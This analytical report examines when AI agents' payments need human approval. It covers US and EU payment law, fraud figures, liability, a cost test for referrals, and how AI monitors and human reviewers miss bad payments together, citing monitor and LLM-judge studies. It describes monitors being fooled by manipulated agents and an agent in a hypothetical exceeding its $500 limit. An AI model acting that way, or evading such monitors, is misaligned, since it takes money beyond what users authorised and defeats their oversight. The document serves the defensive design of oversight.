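Under these requirements, a company needs a reliable record of what the user allowed, which a signed mandate could supply. A person does not have to approve each purchase. A company that meets the requirements will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it.

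Goodwin doubts that a voice prompt or a ticked box is enough of a record. It recommends keeping evidence of what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions. Asking the user to read the merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce the risk further, but Goodwin concedes this would make the product less attractive.

### American businesses and the agreed security procedure

Article 4A limits when a company can cancel a payment order and also determines whether the order binds the company. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order binds a company that authorised it or is responsible for it under the law of agency. If a company authorises its agent to send payment orders and the agent makes a mistake, the bank will probably argue that the company authorised the order.

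An unauthorised order can also bind the company if the company and its bank agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and met its obligations under the procedure. A court therefore has to examine the procedure, and a bank can win even if nobody looked at the payment. Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout*, a law firm's note on this provision, warns that manual review of transactions would drastically slow commerce.

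The wording doesn't rule out using an AI monitor as such a procedure. But the bank and the customer must agree on the procedure, so a monitor that the furniture maker installs without the bank's agreement doesn't count. The procedure must also verify that an order is authentic. Holding an order because it doesn't fit the company's usual pattern arguably does that, but checking whether the workshop needs more timber doesn't.

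The monitor would then have to be commercially reasonable, which is a question of law. The court considers the customer's wishes; the size, type and frequency of its usual orders; the alternatives the bank offered; and the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use. The last factor counts against any new method until other banks adopt it. A court would probably more readily accept a monitor that supplements ordinary authentication than one that replaces it.

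The bank would also have to prove that it followed the procedure, meaning that it ran the check and acted on the result as agreed. Good logs could show this even for a monitor that sometimes gives different answers to the same question, because the bank would not need to prove that the answer was correct.

The furniture maker should be wary of agreeing to such a procedure, because it mainly protects the bank. If the monitor misses a forged order, the company may have to bear the loss. Another rule in Article 4A is more useful to the company. The bank must follow any recorded instruction that restricts which orders it may accept, provided the instruction arrives in time and doesn't contradict their agreement. For example, the company could instruct the bank to pay the timber supplier only at the account on file. If the bank ignored this, it couldn't use the security procedure to charge an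 unauthorised order to the company. The instruction works much like an allowlist, except that the bank enforces it, so a manipulated agent can't change it.

### Europe's link between approval, amount and payee

European payment providers must by default apply strong customer authentication, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out in detail. The payer proves her identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. This generates a code that works only once.

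For a remote payment, the code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The provider must make the payer aware of both, and changing either invalidates the code. If an agent shows the homeowner a $200 plumbing bill and then tries to send $2,000, or to pay someone else, her approval is no longer valid.

One approval can cover a batch of payments, such as a European furniture maker's whole Friday payment run. The code is then tied to the total amount and the listed payees, but the rule doesn't cover how the total is split among them. If an agent overpaid one supplier by €165 and underpaid another by the same amount, the total and the payees would be unchanged, and the code might remain valid.

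The payer may also see the right details and still make a bad payment. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, attributes more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 to manipulation of the payer, where the fraudster persuaded the payer to send the money.

Providers may skip authentication in several situations:

- The payee is on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Creating or changing the list requires authentication.
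- The payment belongs to a series with the same amount and payee, and the payer authenticated the first one.
- The payment is remote and no more than €30, within limits on the number or total value of such payments since the last authentication.
- A business uses a dedicated payment process that the authorities consider at least as secure.

Only the €30 exemption in this list caps the payment amount. So a European company could have an agent pay a €400,000 invoice without a person approving it, if the supplier is on the trusted list and the bank agrees to skip authentication. A person would instead give approval when someone changes the trusted list.

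### The exemption for low-risk payments

Another exemption lets a provider skip authentication when its own software rates a remote payment as low-risk. The software must score each payment using factors that include the payer's spending habits, payment history and location. It must also find no warning signs such as malware, a known type of fraud or an abnormal location.

A good score isn't enough, because the provider's measured fraud rate must also stay at or below a ceiling, and the ceiling gets stricter as the amount rises:

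| Largest exempt payment | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

No provider can use this exemption for payments above €500. A card provider can use it up to that limit only if its fraud is at most €1 per €10,000 of payments.

The provider calculates the rate over 90 days, separately for cards and transfers:

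fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments.

Both parts of this fraction include authenticated and exempt payments, as the EBA repeats in a published answer on the rule. Suppose a card provider handles €1 billion of remote payments, of which €100 million are exempt. If fraud makes up 0.3% of the value of the exempt payments and 0.03% of the others, the total is €570,000, or 0.057%. The provider meets the 0.06% ceiling even though the fraud rate on its exempt payments is five times that ceiling.

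A provider that exceeds a ceiling must report it immediately. If it stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption for that band. It can resume after one quarter at or below the ceiling. Auditors check the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least once every three years after that.

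This is probably the best legal precedent for an AI monitor, since it lets software replace a person's approval only while measured results stay good. It would need changes to work for agents. The rate counts only unauthorised and fraudulent payments, so an agent could pay honest suppliers twice all year without raising it. There is also no limit on false alarms. This does little harm here, because a payer whose payment looks risky usually only has to authenticate it, but it would matter more if the monitor refused payments outright.

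### What the fraud figures can show

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area totaled €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023, according to the EBA and ECB. Fraud made up 0.001% of the value of credit transfers and 0.033% of the value of card payments. For remote card payments exempt because of a low risk score, the rate was about 0.09% in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second.

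Those last two rates are above the overall card rate and above two of the three ceilings, but they don't show that risk scoring fails or that providers broke the rules. The overall card rate includes purchases in shops, where fraud is generally lower. The ceilings apply to all of a provider's remote payments, not just the exempt ones.

Comparing exempt with authenticated payments is just as misleading, because taken at face value it would mean that authentication prevents card fraud but causes transfer fraud. Within the area, card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it, while authenticated credit transfers had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones.

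The more likely explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of payments. The EBA and ECB point out that providers typically authenticate larger or riskier transfers, while many exempt ones go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. With cards, fraudsters may target payments that fall under common exemptions. A fair test would authenticate a random half of the payments that the software rates as low-risk.

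In 2024, users bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because of a tendency to treat every authenticated transfer as authorised. A person's approval may therefore have more effect on who bears the loss than on whether the fraud happens.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The European Union is close to replacing the current rules, but the changes won't affect most payments for about two years. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the Payment Services Regulation in late October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee then approved it by 45 votes to two, and that the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. The main rules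 apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, they will start between November 2028 and January 2029.

The regulation makes providers responsible for more losses. If a fraudster impersonates a consumer's payment provider, the provider must refund the full amount, as long as the consumer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police. According to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the right to a refund doesn't cover consumers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but the provider has to prove that they did. The right also doesn't cover investment and romance scams.

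Under the regulation, the check that a payee's name matches the account number also extends to all credit transfers. Euro-area providers have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025. It should help with the forged email about the timber supplier's new bank details, because the stranger's account would normally be in a different name. The check can detect the mismatch without a person or an AI model, but someone still has to act on the warning.

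### A disputed payment of $5,000

Suppose a homeowner lets an AI agent pay household bills of up to $500 from her bank account. A fraudster emails a forged roofing invoice, and the agent exceeds its limit and transfers $5,000 without any person approving the payment. The fraudster then empties the receiving account.

In the United States, the homeowner most likely bears the whole loss under Regulation E, because she had given the agent her bank login, the agent exceeded the authority she gave it, and she had not told the bank to stop accepting its transfers. Her $500 limit doesn't bind the bank, but it helps her against the company that provides the agent, because she can argue that the company failed to enforce it. Goodwin says such claims depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

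In the European Union, an equivalent sum in euros would be far above €500, so the bank couldn't rely on its risk score. The fraudster isn't on her trusted list, and the payment isn't part of a series. The bank should therefore have asked her to authenticate the payment, and the result depends on how the agent got past that step:

| How the payment went through | Who probably bears the $5,000 |
|---|---|
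| United States: the agent used the login she gave it | The homeowner |
| European Union: the bank didn't ask for authentication | The bank, unless she had authorised the payment |
| European Union: the agent completed the authentication with her phone or codes | Unclear |

The EBA and ECB say that a provider using an exemption from authentication is liable for unauthorised payments. A bank that skips authentication without a valid exemption is very unlikely to be in a better position. It could argue that the homeowner authorised the payment when she appointed the agent, but her $500 limit is good evidence against that. If the agent completed the authentication itself, the bank would have a stronger argument that she authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, though countries differ in how they interpret both terms.

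If the bank had asked the homeowner and she had tapped "approve" without reading, she would probably be worse off than if it had never asked.

### The approver or the operator of the monitor

Some people would put the loss on a named person who approved the payment or set the agent's limits, or on that person's employer. A homeowner, for example, knows whether she ordered a new roof, but her bank doesn't. If she could always get a refund, she would have less reason to set careful limits, and she might be tempted to claim that the agent had overstepped whenever she regretted a purchase.

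Others would put the loss on whoever runs the monitor, because that company can improve it. European legislators have moved some way in this direction. Interviewed by Ifrim (2026) in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird says the new rules link liability more closely to compliance with preventive duties. TechSpot's *EU strikes deal on new payment rules* reports that a provider without appropriate anti-fraud mechanisms will have to reimburse customers for the resulting losses.

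Who should bear the loss depends mainly on who can reduce the number of bad payments at the lowest cost. Suppose an operator's monitor reviews a million payments a month, one in 1,000 is bad, and each bad payment costs $5,000. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would stop 100 more bad payments and save $500,000 a month, so an operator that bears the losses has a strong reason to pay for the improvement. A homeowner who bears her own losses can't retrain the monitor, and the same improvement would save her an average of $500 over 1,000 payments, which might take her years to make.

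Making payers bear the loss also doesn't seem to have kept fraud down. Payers bear most of the losses on European credit transfers, yet the value of fraudulent transfers rose 24% in 2024. This is weak evidence, since fraud might have risen faster if banks had paid for the losses.

Operator liability also has drawbacks. An operator that pays for every bad payment it misses, but not for the trouble caused by late payments, will tend to block too much. It also can't know all of the account holder's unwritten wishes.

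A reasonable division would make the operator pay when a payment breaks a recorded limit or when its checks should have caught the problem. The account holder would bear the loss from payments that stayed within her limits and showed no sign of a problem in the available records. Europe's low-risk exemption already works partly this way, because a provider that chooses to skip authentication is liable for unauthorised payments.

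Applying this division requires knowing which part of the system failed. Davidovic and Tourpe consider liability for agents' payments unresolved. They favour a clear boundary between the AI's decision and the execution of the payment to keep accountability clear. If a rule engine at that boundary records every limit and check, an investigator can tell whether the homeowner set the limit too high or the operator failed to enforce it.

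A company that builds and runs its own monitor bears the loss under either view. If the furniture maker buys its monitor from a software firm, it should settle in the contract who pays when the monitor misses a bad payment, because Article 4A divides losses only between the company and its bank.

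## Which payments still need a person

Whoever would bear the loss from a bad payment has a reason to pay for a person's review if the review is likely to save more than it costs. That comparison gives a test for referral, with five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the payment is bad even though it has passed the automated checks;
- *L*, the amount that would leave the account;
- *r*, the share of that amount that the account holder would get back;
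- *h*, the chance that a person who reviews the payment would catch the problem;
- *c*, the cost of the review, including any delay.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). A review prevents a share *h* of that loss, so a payment should go to a person when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *h* > *c*.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent wants to send $50,000 to a new payee by instant transfer. Suppose also that one such payment in 1,000 is bad, that a person would catch half the bad ones, and that none of the money from the rest could be recovered. A review then saves $25 on average. A five-minute review by a clerk who costs $60 an hour costs $5, so the company should refer the payment to a clerk.

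Suppose the agent buys a $200 garden table by card, with the same *p*. The company would recover 90% of the money if the payment were bad, and the approver catches 14% of bad payments, about the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's coding study. A review saves about a quarter of a cent on average, and it wouldn't be worth $5 even if *p* were a hundred times higher.

The value *h* applies only to bad payments that get past the automated checks, and these may look the most convincing. An approver who catches half of all bad payments could still miss most of them unless she can find out something that isn't in the record.

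### How referrals weaken one another

The test treats each payment separately, but *h* falls as a person gets more payments to review. Suppose a clerk reviews 20 payments a day of $50,000 each, with the same *p*, *r* and *h* as in the first example. The reviews save $500 a day on average and cost $100, a net gain of $400.

The company then considers referring another 180 payments of $12,000 each. At *h* = 0.5, each review would save $6 and cost $5, so all 180 pass the test. But if the extra work lowers *h* to 0.3, the 200 reviews together save $948 and cost $1,000, so the company loses $52 a day instead of gaining $400.

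The fall to 0.3 is an assumption. Anthropic's testers also did worse after many prompts, though perhaps not only because of fatigue.

A better test charges each new referral for the attention it takes from the others. If one more referral lowers *h* by *d*, and the other referred payments have a combined expected loss of *V*, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *h* > *c* + *dV*.

In the example, *h* falls by about 0.001 per extra payment. Once *V* reaches $3,000, another referral therefore costs about $8, made up of $5 for the clerk's time and $3 in bad payments she would otherwise have caught.

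### The cost of human oversight

People's time can become the largest cost of running an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, account for 20 to 25%. When banks use agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of the runs.

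These figures aren't for payments, but human review of payments would probably also cost much more than automated checks. At $5 each, having people review 15% of 10,000 payments would cost $7,500, while a model could check all 10,000 for less than $50, based on the earlier estimate.

A $5 review that saves $25 is worth buying whatever else the agent costs, even if reviews take up a large share of the budget. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler. For payments, a screen showing "new account number, no earlier payments to it" could both lower *c* and raise *h*.

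Human review can cost a firm money through delay as well as through the clerk's time. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that waiting for human approval could leave a firm short of cash or make its hedges against risk less effective. A smaller company might lose an early-payment discount. If the timber supplier offers 2% off an $18,400 invoice for prompt payment, missing the deadline costs $368. Even if only one referral in 100 misses the deadline, the average review costs $3.68 more.

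### Seven kinds of payment

The figures below are invented to show how the test works, and a company would need to replace them with its own.

| Decision | *L* | *p* | *r* | *h* | Expected saving | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment to a payee | $5,000 | 1% | 0 | 0.7 | $35 | $10 |
| Payment to a changed account number | $18,400 | 5% | 0 | 0.9 | $828 | $20 |
| Irreversible transfer | $10,000 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.5 | $10 | $5 |
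| Flight booked on unclear instructions | $600 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | $27 | $2 |
| Forty payments of $499 to one payee | $19,960 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 | $10 | $5 |
| Daily cap raised by $50,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 | $500 | $50 |
| Routine timber invoice | $18,400 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.3 | $0.28 | $5 |

Software has no history to compare a first payment with. It can check that the payee's name matches the account, but a person can ask the colleague who supposedly ordered the goods whether she did. PayRecs, a payment product, lets customers have a person review the first payment to every new vendor, whatever the amount. Its documentation gives the example of a $500 payment, well below the usual threshold, where a call reveals that the request wasn't genuine.

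If *L* were only the $500, a $10 review with *h* = 0.7 would pay for itself only if at least about 3% of first payments were bad. But the second payment to the same vendor doesn't trigger this review, so a fraudster could start with a $500 invoice and follow it with one for $15,000. The company should include in *L* whatever the payee could collect later without another review.

When an account number changes, *h* is high because a call to the supplier settles whether it has moved banks. Meow, a business finance platform, suggests leaving recurring payments under a standing policy and referring one-time payments with altered details to a person. This division would be risky for the furniture maker if a recurring payment stayed under the standing policy after its account number changed. The forged email about the timber supplier's bank affects a recurring payment, so a changed number should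 trigger a referral for recurring payments too.

Irreversibility makes a review more valuable but doesn't justify one by itself. If the $10,000 payment in the table went by card, with 90% recoverable, the expected saving would drop from $10 to $1. An irreversible payment of $20 isn't worth a $5 review at any plausible *p*. Software can identify which network a payment will use, but a person can ask the supplier whether a slower transfer would do. An honest supplier also raises *r*, since it will usually return an overpayment.

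When a payment's instructions are unclear, the person who gave them should review it. If a traveller asks for "the cheapest sensible flight", only she knows whether a one-hour connection is sensible, and she can answer in seconds. A finance clerk would have to guess. Referring such a payment to the wrong person could reduce *h* from nearly 1 to not much above 0.5.

Small payments can avoid review even when they add up to a large sum. At *p* = 0.1% and *h* = 0.5, reviewing one payment of $499 saves about 25 cents, so the test would not refer any of the 40 payments in the table individually, but it would refer their total of $19,960. Testing the total makes sense here because a single cause, such as a manipulated agent, could make all 40 payments bad. Software can add up the payments and refer them to a person, who can find out what they are for and whether someone split a purchase to stay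 under a limit.

Freshfields (2026), a law firm, describes pre-funded "AI wallets" that let an agent spend up to a cap without approval for each transaction. This suits small purchases, and a person decides whether to refill the wallet. If the wallet refills automatically, the cap no longer limits total spending.

A change to the limits deserves review even though no money moves when it happens. The $1 million in the table again assumes that a problem goes unnoticed for 20 working days. New names on the allowlist and changes to the referral rules deserve review for the same reason. Software can verify that the request came from an authorised login, but a person can ask why the company needs a higher limit and whether the need is temporary.

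The person who decides on new limits shouldn't be the one who asked for them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same movement of money. An agent that can add vendors, approve invoices and release payments breaks that rule.

Routine repeat purchases clearly don't need a person to approve each payment. When the payee, account and amount match a long record, a person adds little by checking each invoice. She may find that the workshop no longer needs the timber or that nobody uses a subscription, but she can check for that once a quarter. An expiry date on the mandate would prompt this check without interrupting every payment.

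### Proposals from the IMF note, Singapore and the industry

Davidovic and Tourpe want a person to approve payments that are high-risk *or* high-value, and they suggest thresholds to trigger that approval. Their note gives their own views, not the Fund's policy. The test differs slightly from their proposal because it multiplies risk by value. A large rent payment to the usual landlord might not need a person under the test, but would under a strict reading of their proposal.

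For irreversible payments, they ask for structural safeguards, such as rules that run separately from the agent, but not necessarily for a person to review each payment. They also doubt that human review is enough when many failures happen at once or time is short. If a faulty agent proposes 300 bad payments in a minute, a clerk who reads them one by one can't keep up, so someone needs the power to halt the agent.

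Davidovic and Tourpe also consider human judgement essential for writing the rules, even if software then applies them. This matches the test's result for changes to limits.

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published a more detailed proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with eight financial and payments companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes SAFR as a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, and notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

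According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the checkpoint can allow an action, allow it but flag it for later review, hold it until a person approves it, or stop it. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the firms' case studies include agents that carry out routine payments within a mandate.

The option to pay now and review later is useful to add to the test. It suits refundable card purchases much better than instant transfers to strangers, because reviewing a transfer after it is sent could only prevent future bad payments.

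*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that the framework uses to choose between the outcomes: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Boksic's account is secondhand, and he writes for Treblle, which sells related software. The first two factors correspond to *r* and *L*, and novelty helps to estimate *p*. Regulatory sensitivity matters because a bad payment can cost more than its amount. For example, a $3,000 payment to a company under sanctions could lead to a much larger fine.

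Nothing in the list corresponds to *h* or *c*. The factors help identify dangerous payments, but not whether a person would catch the danger. A separate Singaporean framework from January 2026 comes closer to addressing this. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says that, under the framework, organisations should require human approval at important points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works.

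Payment executives use similar criteria. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives from Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c cite payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information as reasons to involve a person. Their companies sell payment services or automation, so they have an interest in keeping the list short, but it still covers most of the classes that pass the test. It notably omits changes to the limits, although the executives do expect people to set the limits.

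Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, focuses more on whether the review works. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, he recommends referring payments to a person according to customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, giving a large transfer to a new counterparty as an example. He also wants evidence of where people catch serious problems and where they only add delay, which amounts to measuring *h*. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. The test doesn't include that benefit, so a company that needs an approver's signature for its auditors has to count that benefit separately.

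All these proposals depend on a referral reaching someone. Yuno, a payments company, reports that it has repeatedly seen agents refer nothing because nobody had set up a way for them to make referrals.

### Rare large losses and fixed ceilings

The test needs values for *p* and *L*, and for the most damaging payments nobody knows them well. Suppose the furniture maker has made 10,000 payments without a bad one, and the agent now proposes a $400,000 transfer for a new machine. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with any *p* from zero to 0.03%. With *r* = 0 and *h* = 0.5, a review could be worth anything from $0 to $60. That range is too narrow, because the earlier payments were mostly small ones to familiar suppliers. Fraudsters also change *p* when they learn which payments go through without review.

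*L* is also hard to estimate, because the harm from a very large loss can far exceed the amount of the payment. The test gives a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $400,000 the same weight as a certain loss of $400. But a company with $300,000 in reserve could easily absorb the $400 loss and might not survive the $400,000 one.

These are good objections to using the test alone, and a sensible response is to add a fixed ceiling above which a person always decides, however safe the payment looks. The company can choose the ceiling without knowing *p*, by asking how much it could lose and still pay its wages and suppliers. Europe's authentication exemption for low-risk payments has a similar ceiling of €500, which applies however good the risk score is.

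The ceiling should apply to running totals as well as single payments. If the furniture maker can afford to lose $60,000, it could require a person's approval whenever unreviewed payments in a week would exceed that sum, with a lower ceiling for each payee. It would need to exclude routine bills to established suppliers from the total, or they would need a person's approval almost every week. These bills would need their own caps.

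Having a person review every payment that reaches a set ceiling is affordable if few payments do. If 50 payments in every 10,000 reach it, and a reviewer spends an hour on each at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $3,000 per 10,000 payments. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one $400,000 loss in about 1.3 million payments.

A ceiling on automated approvals ensures that a person decides on larger payments, but that person can still decide badly, as the three people who approved Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment did. The reviewer of the $400,000 transfer should have the hour to check it, a screen that shows how much money will leave the company, and the phone number of someone at the machine's manufacturer who can confirm the account.

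## How rules, a model and a person can be combined

A company that keeps a person for its largest payments still needs a way to review the rest, and it will often have both a rule engine and an AI monitor available. Combining two reviewers helps less the more often they miss the same bad payments (shared errors), as is the case with two human approvers.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses a share *a* of bad payments and another misses a share *b*. If their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

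*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

When ρ is 0, the misses are independent and both reviewers miss a fraction *ab* of the bad payments. When ρ is positive, a bad payment that gets past one reviewer is more likely than average to get past the other.

If a monitor misses 10% of bad payments, a clerk misses 20%, and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), only 2% get past both, so the clerk stops four-fifths of what the monitor missed. At ρ = 0.5, 8% get past both and the clerk stops only one-fifth of what the monitor missed, even though her own catch rate is still 80%. At a ρ of about 0.67, she would stop none of the payments the monitor missed.

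Anthropic's study of coding commands provides the data to calculate this overlap for a real monitor and real people. The monitor caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic reports that the testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring consent from both would therefore have raised the total caught to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused 5% of the commands that the monitor missed and 15% of those it caught, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. If their misses had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Presumably some commands looked less dangerous, and both the testers and the monitor were more likely to miss those.

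The correlation in this study is only about 0.09, but it couldn't be higher than about 0.14 when one reviewer misses 11% and the other 86%. The share of the first reviewer's misses that the second would catch is a more useful measure. When an automated reviewer goes first, this share is the *h* in the referral test. It was about 5% for a tired person rereading the same prompts.

Giving a second reviewer a different source of facts, such as a phone call to the supplier, will probably help a company catch more of the bad payments its first reviewer misses than hiring a more careful second reviewer would.

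### A second model's veto

Some companies might prefer to add another model, which is cheaper than a clerk. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, published in October, keeps an operation such as a refund fixed and changes only the permission for it. For example, an employee may make the refund while her delegated authority is active, but not after someone revokes it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that treats every refund as suspicious gets half the versions wrong.

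Two of the eight reviewers that Jing and colleagues tested made no mistakes on the 160 test cases from these scenarios. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and Safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks content against a written policy. A second reviewer can't improve on a perfect score, so the researchers tested combinations on a different set of 1,215 requests. These came from public examples for two access-control programs, and most were about whether a user could open or change a file or record. The results below therefore don't concern refunds or payments.

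| Models that must consent | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Requiring Safeguard's consent as well as Qwen3.5-27B's removed one wrong approval and blocked 171 lawful requests. If a company started with the smaller Qwen model, adding the larger one would remove 260 wrong approvals and lose only eight lawful ones. Adding them in the opposite order would remove no wrong approvals and lose 109 lawful ones. A veto is worth adding when the first reviewer is weak and the second is strong, but the company might then do almost as well by replacing the first reviewer with the second.

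On this test, adding Safeguard pays off only if a wrong approval costs at least 171 times as much as a wrong refusal. But 37% of the test requests were forbidden, a far higher share than any company would expect among its payments. By Jing and colleagues' formula for adjusting the ratio, it rises to about 100,000 if one request in 1,000 is forbidden. If a clerk can clear a wrong refusal for $5, the average wrong approval would then have to cost about $500,000 for Safeguard to pay off. The exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on a single wrong approval, but even a ratio ten times lower would rule out this second model for ordinary invoices.

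### Leniency shared by five models

Using models from different developers may help avoid shared errors, though a study from Visa's research arm suggests that such models can still be biased in the same direction. Mixing developers would at least avoid the situation in Project Vend, where the shopkeeper and its manager ran on the same model and both supported the same illegal onion contract.

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain why some types of merchant, such as telemarketers, are riskier than others, such as grocery stores. Each model then scored all the explanations out of 10, including its own. Twenty-six payments experts also scored them, without knowing which model had written which.

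The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'. Scores were above the experts' average in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author, so the gap was not just due to one model. A company that averaged the five scores would still have got a more lenient result than the experts gave.

The models differed much more in how they scored themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 0.77 points higher than the other four judges did on average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 higher, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each scored theirs about 0.3 lower. Hiding which model wrote each explanation reduced these biases by about a quarter on average but didn't reverse any of them.

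Comparing the five models with one another can reveal that Gemini favours itself, but not that all five are too lenient. If every model scored an explanation two points too high, they would agree perfectly. Only comparison with the human experts revealed the shared leniency. Two AI monitors could also share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that a payment is good.

Wang and colleagues suggest combining judges with different biases and adjusting each model's scores to a common standard. The adjustment could correct a model that always scores half a point too high, but it wouldn't help if all the models misread the same forged invoice. The study provides no estimate of how often that happens, because its models graded written explanations and didn't approve payments. All five models are now several generations old.

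### Four ways to combine reviewers

The strictest arrangement releases a payment only if every reviewer approves it. It misses no more bad payments than its best reviewer would alone, but it also stops every harmless payment that any reviewer would stop. That may be acceptable for a handful of large, irreversible transfers each week. The 171 lawful requests that Safeguard blocked suggest that it could stop too many harmless payments if applied to thousands of routine invoices.

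A monitor can instead decide most payments itself and refer the doubtful ones to a person, who can release the false alarms. This costs far less than having people read everything. But the person never sees the bad payments the monitor missed, and may release some that it was right to stop. If the monitor flags 80% of bad payments and the person recognises 90% of those, together they stop 72% of bad payments, whereas refusing every flagged payment would stop 80%.

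Some companies may let the monitor decide alone and have a person audit a random sample afterwards. With 10,000 payments a day, a 1% sample means 100 payments, or about 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. If two bad payments got past the monitor that day, the audit has about a 2% chance of finding at least one, even if the auditor recognises every bad payment she reads. Repeated fraud is easier to catch. If an agent pays the same fraudster 40 times, the sample will include at least one of those payments about a third of the time.

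An audit usually comes too late to recover an instant transfer, but it can measure what the monitor misses in real work. If the monitor misses two bad payments a day, it misses 500 over 250 working days, and a 1% sample would contain about five of them. The auditor should sample from all the payments that went out, including those the monitor rated safest, because these will include payments from any fraudster who has learned how to get a good rating. It would also be sensible to sample large payments more heavily, as long as small ones could still be selected.

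The last option is to hold large payments for a day before sending them. This is only useful if someone learns something new during the delay. Citigroup discovered both the Revlon error and the $81 trillion credit within about a day, but it found the $81 trillion credit through its balances, which a payment on hold doesn't change. During the delay, the furniture maker's software could write to the timber supplier at its old address to say that $20,300 will go to a new account tomorrow, and it could show the finance team what the balances would be after the payment.

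Holding a payment does little harm if the invoice isn't due yet, but if it is due, the hold defeats the purpose of an instant network. Urgent payments will need an exception, but fraudsters often claim urgency, so every request to skip the hold should go to a person.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Nobody seems to have run a large randomised trial of these arrangements on payments, but medicine has a good one on a similar problem. In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every screening mammogram, and nearly all are normal. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI software helped decide how many radiologists read each scan.

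Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the procedure worked:

1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans with a score of 10 went to two.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the scan without the marks first, then with them.
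4. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the alarm was obviously false.
5. Radiologists could take a doubtful case to a meeting, where two of them decided together.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 338 compared with 262, without a significant rise in false positives.

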